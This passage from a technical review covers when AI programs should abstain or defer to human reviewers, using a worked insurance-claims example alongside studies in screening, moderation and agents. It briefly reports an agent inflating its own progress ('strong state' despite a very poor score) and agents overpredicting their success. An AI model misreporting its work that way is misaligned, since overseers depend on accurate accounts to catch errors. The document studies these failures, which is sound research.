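Only GSM-MC draws on the same problems as the calibration data. On MiP and MMLU, where answerable questions needed longer reasoning, the length rule stopped far too many of them, while the doubt rule still worked well. Without any rule, the models abstained on fewer than 10% of the unanswerable questions in each set. The doubt rule can't help if a model is wrong without writing down any doubt. Xie and colleagues leave open what should happen after a stop, such as whether to ask the user for the missing fact.

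### Evidence from real use

Unlike these tests, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies an agent doing real work for users. It uses data from about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%).

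This shows that a widely used agent asks more often when tasks are harder, but not that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. It also classified the sessions with its own model, and it reports no error rate for the steps where the agent didn't ask.

### Supervised runs, wrong plans and unread questions

An insurer would probably collect its calibration data while handlers supervise the agent and correct each mistake at once. An agent working alone would continue from its mistakes and reach situations that never occurred in the supervised runs. KnowNo's proof avoids this problem only by counting such a run as a failure, and it does not bound the damage the agent does afterwards.

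A wrong plan can also look safe at every step. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file, for example, might then apply that customer's policy perfectly, with 99% confidence at each step. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, found that agents tended to commit to a method early and treat later steps as confirming it. One agent described its work as in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method.

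Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their own success. Some agents predicted they would succeed on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 22%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from prompts that told the agent to look for bugs. By contrast, the estimates in Shaikh's experiment improved as the work went on, possibly because a program learned to make them from labelled runs instead of asking the model for its opinion. The insurer should therefore test an estimate of success for the whole claim, not just for each step.

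Finally, people may approve an agent's requests to act without reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with that check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files.

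When questions go unread, the threshold for asking rises. If a handler catches only 13.6% of errors, a £15 question before a £1,000 deletion is worth asking only when the error probability is above 11%, compared with 1.5% if the handler caught every error. At a 5% catch rate, the threshold is 30%. Asking less often may help. In Anthropic's sample of about a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only before those would ask about once in 125 actions. It could also ask about its plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, though some may have changed their minds rather than found an error.

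## Which cases should go to a person?

A program's uncertainty about a case is a reason to refer it to a person only if the person is likely to do better. Suppose the insurer's staff wrongly decide 2% of the claims in band D, where a phone call to the customer usually resolves the claim, and 30% of those in band E, where the evidence is poor for everyone. A wrong decision still costs £100 and a review costs £15.

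| Claims sent to staff | Program's errors | Staff's errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 0 | £8,900 | £0 | £8,900 |
| Band D | 69 | 2 | £7,100 | £1,500 | £8,600 |
| Band E | 49 | 30 | £7,900 | £1,500 | £9,400 |
| Bands D and E | 29 | 32 | £6,100 | £3,000 | £9,100 |

Sending both bands to staff gives the fewest wrong decisions, but it costs £200 more than sending none. The cheapest policy is to send band D and let the program decide band E, even though its confidence is lower there. No confidence threshold can produce this policy, because a threshold that sends band D also sends every band with lower confidence.

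The insurer should defer a claim when:

program's expected loss > cost of a review + reviewer's expected loss

In band D, the program's expected loss is £20 and a review costs £15 plus £2 in expected errors, so the claim should go to staff. In band E, the program's expected loss is £40 and a review's expected cost is £45, so the program should decide the claim. With these costs, a review saves money only if the reviewer's error rate is more than 15 percentage points below the program's. If the reviewer never errs, this is Chow's rule.

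### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this problem learning to defer. They train a program to minimise the loss from the final decisions, whoever makes them, and they prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the reviewer has the same loss on every case. In one of their examples, a program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but it should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

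The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, using them to predict who would reoffend. A second classifier stood in for the judge, and in one test they flipped about 30% of its predictions for younger defendants. The program learned to send this simulated judge more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The final decisions were more accurate than with ordinary rejection at every deferral rate. But the simulated judge's inputs also included whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge would know and which is part of the outcome it had to predict.

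Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as an extra class. The insurer's program would then have three outputs, "covered", "not covered" and "defer", and the softmax function gives each a share q. Their surrogate loss for one training case is:

−log q(right class) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

Training raises the share of the right class on every case, and the share of "defer" on cases the reviewer got right. The program defers when "defer" has the largest share. Mozannar and Sontag prove that an unrestricted program that minimises the training loss defers exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the program.

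At the minimum, each class gets its true probability and "defer" gets the reviewer's accuracy, all divided by 1 plus that accuracy. For a band D claim that is probably covered, "covered" gets 0.80/1.98, or 40%, "not covered" gets 10%, and "defer" gets 0.98/1.98, or 49%. In band E the shares are 35%, 24% and 41%. The program would defer there too, because this version leaves out the £15 fee. A more general version weights each option by how much less it costs than the most expensive option for that case. With the fee included, it leaves band E to the program.

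The classifier and the deferral rule are trained together so that the classifier can concentrate on cases where the reviewer is weak. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems with two groups of cases, a reviewer who was reliable on one group, and a classifier that could draw only straight-line boundaries. Joint training scored an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than a baseline that modelled the task and the reviewer separately. That gain required a modified loss in which the classifier ignores every training case that the reviewer got right. With the loss above, joint training only matched the baseline.

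The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger network and a simulated reviewer who knew some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat the same baseline by about 1 percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, the gap was much larger (70.1% against 62.3%), partly because the baseline has to train two networks on the same few images.

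### Problems with shared outputs

In Mozannar and Sontag's design, "defer" and the classes share a fixed total, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this causes problems, especially when there are several reviewers, each with a separate "defer" output.

Even with a single reviewer, the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy can exceed 100%. The insurer calculates it as q/(1 − q), where q is the share the network gives to "defer". If an imperfectly trained network gives "defer" a share of 60%, the estimate is 150%. Montreuil and colleagues credit this finding to Verma and colleagues (2022), and also cite work from the same year by Narasimhan and colleagues, who found that training with a reviewer can leave the classifier itself poorly trained.

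Adding reviewers makes the problem worse, because each one who is right adds a term to the loss. If six of eight claims handlers get a claim right, that claim has seven times its usual influence on training. Claims that most handlers get right tend to be easy, so training focuses on them instead of on claims where the choice between program and person is close. Adding identical copies of one handler pushes all the shares towards zero, even though it should change nothing.

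A 2026 repair called PiCCE rewards only the highest-scoring correct reviewer in each case. Montreuil and colleagues show that training then lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers, as if they had been wrong. A reviewer who gets a small lead by chance early in training can keep it, and a specialist in a rare kind of case may never be chosen. A different loss from 2025 rewards the combined share of all correct options, but it does not favour a better reviewer over a worse one when both are right.

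Montreuil and colleagues propose separating the outputs. A softmax gives the class probabilities, and each reviewer gets an independent estimate, between 0 and 1, of that reviewer's chance of being right. For band D, an ideal network would output 80% and 20% for the classes and 98% for the staff, and the insurer could compare these directly after allowing for the fee. They prove a bound on the excess error that doesn't grow with the number of reviewers, if each reviewer keeps the same weight in training. They report that, of the methods they compared, only this one both stayed stable as they added reviewers and beat the classifier alone on all three real datasets.

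This design is close to the separate baseline that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. The class probabilities learn from every case alike, so a simple classifier can't specialise in what the staff find hard. For a large network with plenty of data, that probably matters little. The joint losses don't guarantee this specialisation either. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that Mozannar and Sontag's loss and its extensions are not "realizable H-consistent": even if some classifier and deferral rule within the permitted set would make no errors together, minimising the loss may not find them. (*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also traces the history of these losses.)

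### Adding deferral to a finished program

An insurer that is happy with its program can leave it alone and train only the deferral rule. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes such post-hoc estimators for a pair of models. With a handler in place of the second model, the insurer would compute this number for each labelled claim:

z = [1 if the handler was right] − [1 if the program was right]

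The value z is 1 if only the handler was right, −1 if only the program was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. A small model then learns to predict z from the program's output probabilities. In the example, z averages 0.18 in band D and 0.10 in band E, so the insurer should defer when the prediction is above 0.15. If the handler's successes are hard to predict, the learned rule may be no different from a plain confidence threshold.

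Routing a case to a stronger model has the same form, with the cost of running that model in place of the review fee. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) assigns each model a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer plus a fee, and trains only the router. If one large model is best on most inputs, routers tend to send it almost everything and underuse cheaper specialists. Their method adjusts the training margins to counter this. They report that on MMLU questions it made better use of language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model is also much easier to study than a person, since the insurer can run it on every past claim.

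### What the reviewer gets to see

Sending band E to staff may be a poor choice only because the claim form contains so little information. Suppose a dated photograph costs £5 to obtain and cuts the staff error rate from 30% to 5%. A review then costs £15 for the handler's time, £5 for the photograph and £5 in expected errors. The total is £25, compared with £40 for the program, so band E should now go to staff.

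Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a program to choose the reviewer and the extra information together, before it sees that information. It has to choose them together because a photograph may help one reviewer a great deal and another not at all. They show that a natural way of combining two separate losses can lead the program to pick the wrong reviewer, because an expensive source of information counts against a reviewer even if the program would never buy it.

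A reviewer's answer may also be useful even if it is usually wrong. If a surveyor overestimates every repair by about £500, the insurer can subtract £500. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for numerical forecasts that learns such corrections while it learns whom to ask. Early corrections are poor, so a program that judges the surveyor by the first corrected estimates may stop asking too soon. On four test streams, the method had a lower total cost, fees included, than seven others that used the answers unchanged.

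### How much data on reviewers is enough?

To train a deferral rule, the insurer needs past claims for which it knows what the program saw, what a handler decided and what the right decision was. The right decision has to come from another source, such as a senior panel or a later investigation, because using the handler's own decision would make the handler's error rate zero by definition. Handlers must also have decided some claims that the program would normally decide, since otherwise the insurer can't tell how accurate handlers would be on those claims.

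One hundred claims per band is not enough to tell where review is worthwhile. If staff got 30 of 100 claims wrong in band E, the 95% interval for their error rate would run from 21% to 40%. Review is worthwhile there only if that rate is below 25%, which falls inside the interval. For band D, 2 errors in 100 give an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%, which includes the break-even rate of 5%. At a 30% error rate, it would take about 320 claims in band E to bring the lower end of the interval up to 25%, even if the program's own error rate were known exactly.

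Estimating each handler's error rate separately multiplies the work. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes, but pooling hides individual strengths. Mozannar and Sontag instead used 5,000 images with reviewer labels to train a model to predict where the reviewer would err, then used its predictions for another 50,000 images without reviewer labels. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for the separate baseline, which did no better than the simulated reviewer alone, at 95.2%.

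The insurer should also measure the whole system's error rates for each group. In a test by Mozannar and Sontag on offensive tweets, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was only 3 points. Yet when the separate baseline divided the tweets between them, the gap in the final decisions was 45 points. Deferral changes which tweets the classifier and the reviewer each decide, so you can't infer the system's gap from their separate error rates.

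Most of this evidence comes from simulated reviewers. When a reviewer is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five, the errors are easy to predict because the program only has to recognise the class. A handler's errors may be far less regular, and many may come from the same missing facts that mislead the program. Even in the test with 5,000 labels, Mozannar and Sontag drew each of the reviewer's answers at random from the labels of about 50 people, which averages away anything that one of them was especially good at. These experiments show that a program can exploit a pattern in a reviewer's errors when there is one, but they are weak evidence that real reviewers have patterns strong enough to be worth exploiting.

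### More cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day, the threshold sends 200 of them to staff, and staff can handle 150. The backlog grows by 50 claims a day. After 20 working days, 1,000 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven working days. A capacity limit sets a minimum level of coverage, so the insurer has to raise the price it assigns to each review until only 150 claims a day are worth sending.

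The insurer also has to send the right 150 claims to staff. Staff salaries are fixed in the short run, so the aim is to prevent as many errors as possible. If the insurer first sends the claims the program is least confident about, staff get all of band E and half of band D, and prevent 10 + 9 = 19 errors. If it sends the claims where staff have the biggest advantage over the program, they get all of band D and half of band E, and prevent 18 + 5 = 23 errors. No claim in bands A to C would be a better use of their time, because the program's error rate there is at most 10%.

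Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy always has this form. Each agent a, human or machine, has an expected accuracy μ on case x and a fixed price λ, and the case goes to the agent with the highest value of:

μ_a(x) − λ_a

The last claims the insurer sends to reviewers come from band E, where a review improves accuracy by 10 percentage points. An extra review would therefore save £10 but cost £15, so hiring more reviewers would not be worthwhile. If reviewers never made mistakes, hiring more would be worthwhile for the same backlog.

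To keep staff within their share of claims, the program subtracts a penalty from their expected accuracy. The insurer won't know the right penalty in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running counter. If staff should get 15% of claims, the counter rises by 0.85 whenever a claim goes to them and falls by 0.15 whenever one doesn't, but never below zero. The penalty is a multiple of the counter, so a run of referrals makes the next one less likely. A small multiple brings decisions closer to the best policy in the long run but lets staff exceed their share by more in the meantime.

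Wu and colleagues report consistent gains with human annotators, classifiers and language models. Their baselines are weak, because they assign cases without using their content. An insurer would want a comparison with sending staff the 15% of claims on which the program is least confident. The method also assumes that the correct answer becomes known after each decision, and it requires that staff receive 15% of claims even if the program is better on every one.

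A fixed share takes no account of how busy staff are at the moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the cost of a referral. Suppose each waiting claim costs the insurer £1 an hour, and its only handler has a 50% chance of finishing a claim in any given hour. By their formula, clearing a queue of b claims costs an average of b(b + 1) pounds. Adding a claim to an empty queue therefore costs £2, while adding a tenth claim to nine others costs £20. With the £15 fee and a handler who never errs, the program should refer claims with an error probability above 17% when the queue is empty and above 35% when nine are waiting. Band D would go to the handler only at quiet times. (The full rule also allows for claims that arrive later.)

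Their program starts with no estimate of how often it is right at each confidence level. It can estimate this only from the cases it refers, after an expert has finished them. If it used its average accuracy so far, it might stop referring cases at some level after a lucky run, and would then get no more data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues instead use a lower confidence bound on the accuracy, so the program refers more cases while it has little data. They prove that the total extra loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the extra loss per case shrinks.

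They tested this on 50,000 medical exam questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential when they were slower. The experts in this setup are always right, so it can't represent staff who get 30% of band E wrong.

### Reviewers whose skill changes

Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% later in the morning. If the insurer's staff were wrong on 2% of band D in the morning and 8% by late afternoon, band D should go to them only in the morning, because a late-afternoon review would cost £23, including expected errors, compared with £20 for the program's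 decision.

Mou and colleagues extended Mozannar and Sontag's loss in two ways. One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in a working session. The other uses a network with a memory, which also receives the result of the reviewer's latest checked decision. They compared both with the standard method, which ignores time. In the image tests, the simulated reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators over 50 images. In the tweet tests, the curves were artificial and covered 10 tweets.

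| Test | Standard method | Separate outputs | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Images, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Images, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

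The figures are the accuracy of the final decisions. In the image tests, the network with memory lost at most 0.4 points without feedback about the reviewer, so nearly all of its gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. A third test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The system's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

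They also replayed the annotators' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. This support is weaker than it looks because the replayed answers are the same 200 per person they had used to build the accuracy curves for training, so the program had in effect learned in advance when each annotator's accuracy would drop. A fairer test would train on one session and replay another. Large declines were also rare in this dataset: Mou and colleagues found nine annotators, out of roughly 2,500 judging by the dataset's size, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the halves of a session, and chance could account for some of those.

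An insurer whose staff tire on a regular schedule could get much of the benefit by measuring their error rates at different times of day and using the rate for the current time in the deferral rule. Unexpected changes are harder, because the program gets a handler's results only on the claims it refers. If it stops referring claims to a tired handler, it has no data on whether the handler has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional claim as a test. They also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

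## What happens when rejected cases reach human reviewers?

To decide which cases to send to staff, an insurer needs to know how often staff get those cases wrong. Most studies of deferral simulate that error rate or take it from old records. But people may work differently when a program chooses their cases. The strongest evidence from live use comes from breast screening, although the program there did not abstain.

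### A randomised trial in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

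| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Earlier results, summarised in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, showed 29% more detected cancers and a 44% lower reading workload.

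The trial's main aim was to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. It narrowly succeeded, because the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. That interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite the university's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases". The rise in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

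MASAI tested triage by disease risk, which differs from abstention on low confidence when the program is confident that a patient has cancer:

| Program's estimated chance of cancer | Triage by risk | Abstention on low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One radiologist | Program answers "no cancer" |
| 40% | Two radiologists | Program abstains |
| 98% | Two radiologists | Program answers "cancer" |

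The percentages are only illustrative. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a program cleared women on its own. It also tested the triage and the marks on the images together, so the extra detections may come from either.

### Abstention on stored scans

Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated abstention on German screening records. Their program decided the examinations it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. The program alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. On data from outside sites, it decided 63% of the examinations, and the combination detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage points more of the healthy women.

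Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, which uses past cases to learn the scores at which a clinician is more reliable than the AI system. On records from a UK screening programme, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians.

Both studies reused decisions that radiologists had made during ordinary work. This approach assumes that a radiologist would decide a referred case the same way after a program had removed the easy ones, and stored data can't test that assumption.

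A third study tested a program that reads chest X-rays. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reported in November that abstention cut the program's errors by 25–36%. The journal article on which this report is based appears to be the final version of a preprint by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, which uses the same type of network and rejection rule and the same three test collections. The program estimates the probability of four findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and treats a finding as uncertain when its probability is too close to 50%.

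The results changed between versions. In the preprint, the program accepted an image if it was confident about at least one of the four findings. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the AUROC among accepted cases fell for three findings, even though the program rejected 29–46% of cases for them. In the revised manuscript, *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), the program decides separately for each finding whether to abstain. The manuscript's summary reports that when the program answered 70% of cases on the NIH images, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly) rose by 4 to 9 points. Yesil reports a rise of 7 to 9 points, with figures that imply the balanced error rate was still at least 12% after abstention. No radiologist read the rejected findings, so the study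 shows only that the program's remaining answers improved.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) describes a failure of selective prediction when programs classify clinical conditions from several types of data, and reports that common summary measures can hide this failure.

### Content moderation and insurance documents

Websites use language models to decide whether posts break their rules, and send some decisions to human moderators. Bachar, Levi and colleagues at the advertising technology company Zefr, the Technion and Reichman University trained a small model to predict when the language model is wrong (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The small model's inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers and the language model's stated confidence.

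The study attracted attention for a large cost saving with GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts. ZDNet Korea reported that accuracy rose from 81% to 94% while the share of decisions sent to people fell from 37% to 16%. But those two figures are F1 scores for predicting whether the language model is right, not the accuracy of moderation. The published scores and review counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened to the 900 test decisions, 150 of which the language model got wrong:

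| Rule | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors left | Published cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Threshold on the margin between the top two answers | 331 | 117 | 33 | $132 | $207 |
| Bachar and colleagues | 148 | 105 | 45 | $38 | $118 |

With perfect reviewers, the new rule leaves more errors than the older one because it sends fewer than half as many decisions to review. The published costs are also too low, because the paper's formula adds a charge for every error reviewers miss and also subtracts an amount for every error they catch, when catching an error only avoids the charge. Without that subtraction, and with a review costing 64% as much as an error, as the paper states, the new rule costs 43% less than the margin rule but only 7% less than reviewing nothing. These results all come from stored data. On a second dataset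 of videos in 12 languages, the results varied by language model.

The study's more useful idea is to record why the language model is uncertain. It can answer "inconclusive evidence" if, for example, a video frame is unclear, or "inconclusive definition" if the rules don't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rules. An insurer could do the same. If a claim for a stained ceiling lacks a photograph, a handler can ask for one. If the policy doesn't mention home batteries, handlers may disagree about what it covers, and someone needs to rewrite it. Removing these two signals clearly raised costs for two of Google's Gemini models, but the experiments did not test whether the stated reasons were right or whether the proposed routing helped.

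Disagreement between people is a poor measure of the chance of an error. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that the two were nearly unrelated in a moderation task. For the low-cost model it studied, the model's own confidence was better at reducing costs, while another signal was better at finding posts that people disagreed about.

*From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes how a large insurance organisation used Microsoft software to extract values from documents and decide which ones people should check. A separate model estimates how reliable each value is, and the software links the value to its source in the document. Microsoft reports nearly 50% less human review than with previous systems.

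This is a vendor's claim about an unnamed customer, and it leaves out the error rate among values that nobody checked. An insurer can halve its reviews just by lowering the threshold. The post's accuracy figure of over 97% is for classifying pages, so it doesn't give that error rate.

### How the program's message changes the reviewer's answer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what people do with deferred cases. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 photographs that a program had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The program's own answer was right for half of the photographs.

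| | Program's answer hidden | Program's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Participant told that the program deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The table gives the participants' accuracy, with the right-hand column calculated from averages in the paper. Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Showing them the program's answer lowered it overall. Showing the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the program was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the program was wrong. People already tended to agree with the program's right answers, so its wrong answers could change more minds.

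The harm therefore depends on how often the program is right about the cases it defers. Given the two effects above, showing its answer would help if it were right more than 63% of the time. It was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred, before the researchers balanced the sample, so in practice the harm might have been less than one point. The insurer's program is right on 70% of the claims in bands D and E, so the same effects would make showing its answer slightly helpful. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other data or to experts. Two wildlife experts who took the test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed.

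The benefit of the message may also fade for someone who reviews only deferred cases, because they would see it every time, while participants saw it on half of their photographs.

The effect of wrong answers in this experiment is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a program's output too much. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* cites studies in which intensive-care doctors followed a program against their own judgement and radiologists accepted wrong suggestions despite contrary evidence in the image. People can also trust programs too little. In El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says doctors ignore about half of the warnings from electronic record systems.

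### A queue of only hard cases

An insurer can badly underestimate its reviewers' errors by testing them on ordinary claims. Suppose staff get 2% of the claims in bands A to D wrong and 30% of those in band E. If 100 of every 1,000 claims fall in band E, their overall error rate is 4.8%. If the program sends them only bands D and E, with 100 claims in each, they get 32 of the 200 wrong, or 16%, even though their skill has not changed.

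In the wildlife study, participants who saw deferred photographs without any message were right 58.4% of the time, whereas individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a broader set. The people and the mix of photographs differed, so not all of the gap comes from difficulty. But participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, on photographs that the program had got wrong.

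Medical programs can send reviewers a similarly difficult mix of cases. In a test on images of the digestive tract, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that when a program answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about, those cases were mostly normal, and most of the abnormalities were in the other 75%. Gueta (2026) reports in ynet's *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* that professionals in an Israeli study correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained highly confident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which rejected cases need a second opinion.

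Hard cases also take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their program would cut monthly review from 109,000 photographs to about 1,000, and from 302 hours to 3. But they calculated the 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photograph, although they say easy ones take one second. If each easy photograph takes one second, reviewing all 109,000 would take about 33 hours, and the program would remove 99% of the photographs but only about 91% of the work.

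Fatigue may add to these problems. In the study cited by Mou and colleagues, radiologists reading an ordinary mix of mammograms correctly cleared fewer healthy patients later in the morning. A day of only hard cases would plausibly be more tiring, but none of the experiments above followed reviewers long enough to show it.

### Can a better interface or more staff fix this?

Supporters of deferral could argue that these are problems of workplace design. The insurer could hide the program's answer until the handler has decided, show the relevant page of the claim, mix in some easy claims and limit the length of shifts. The wildlife study gives this argument some support, since a single sentence about deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 points. A program can also check the reviewers' work. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) lists finding moderators' mistakes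 as a possible use of language models.

Other proposed interfaces still lack this kind of test. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that tells radiologists how reliable the program's reading of a mammogram is. Hall reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, of 94.6%. Neither figure shows that radiologists became better at rejecting wrong readings. The test sample also probably contained far more cancers than usual, because a negative predictive value of 94.6% would be poor in ordinary screening. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a program that called every mammogram negative would score above 99%.

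The MIT researchers in the Brighter Side report instead prompted language models to admit uncertainty and ask questions. On 200 difficult medical scenarios, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's replies that asked for more information rose from 7.8% to 97.3%. No clinicians took part, and a model that almost always asks for more information does little to help a doctor tell which cases need it.

Better design can reduce errors from the program's influence, but it can't supply missing evidence. Even under the best condition in the wildlife study, participants were wrong 38% of the time. More staff may not help much either. Two handlers who each get 30% of band E claims wrong will both be wrong on only 9% if their errors are independent, and a third person can settle the disagreements. But if both make mistakes because the same photograph is missing, they will be wrong on the same 30%.

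### Errors in the cases nobody reviews

Once the program is running, the insurer learns the right decision mainly for claims that the program sends to staff. With the threshold at 90%, handlers review 200 of every 1,000 claims and can find most of the 60 that the program would have got wrong. Nobody checks the other 800, which contain 29 errors. Customers may appeal if the program wrongly refuses their claims, but they have no reason to complain about a wrong payment.

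Reviewing only the rejected cases leaves confident errors hidden. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a program got 34 of 1,000 images wrong. It withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were errors, so a hospital that checked only those would miss the other 22 errors. Current language models can have the same problem. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which several would have scored much better by saying "I don't know" more often.

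In breast screening, many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, which reveals some of the errors. The MASAI researchers followed the women for two years, so they could count interval cancers. An insurer usually has no such delayed signal and has to look for errors itself.

The simplest way to check the error rate among claims the program decided is to audit a random sample of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − p)^n. For 300 audits, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. An insurer that finds no errors in 300 random audits can therefore be 95% confident that the program's error rate on these claims is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of audits gives the approximate 95% upper limit.

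The insurer in the example should expect a worse result because its error rate is 3.6%. It would find about 11 errors in 300 audits, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6.0% on the error rate. That is low enough to rule out a very high error rate, but too high to certify a 5% cap.

If 1,000 claims arrive each day, the insurer can complete 300 audits in 20 working days by checking 15 answered claims a day. At £15 each, the audits cost £225 a day, compared with £3,000 for reviewing the rejected claims. Reviewer capacity is limited, so audits may displace some of those reviews.

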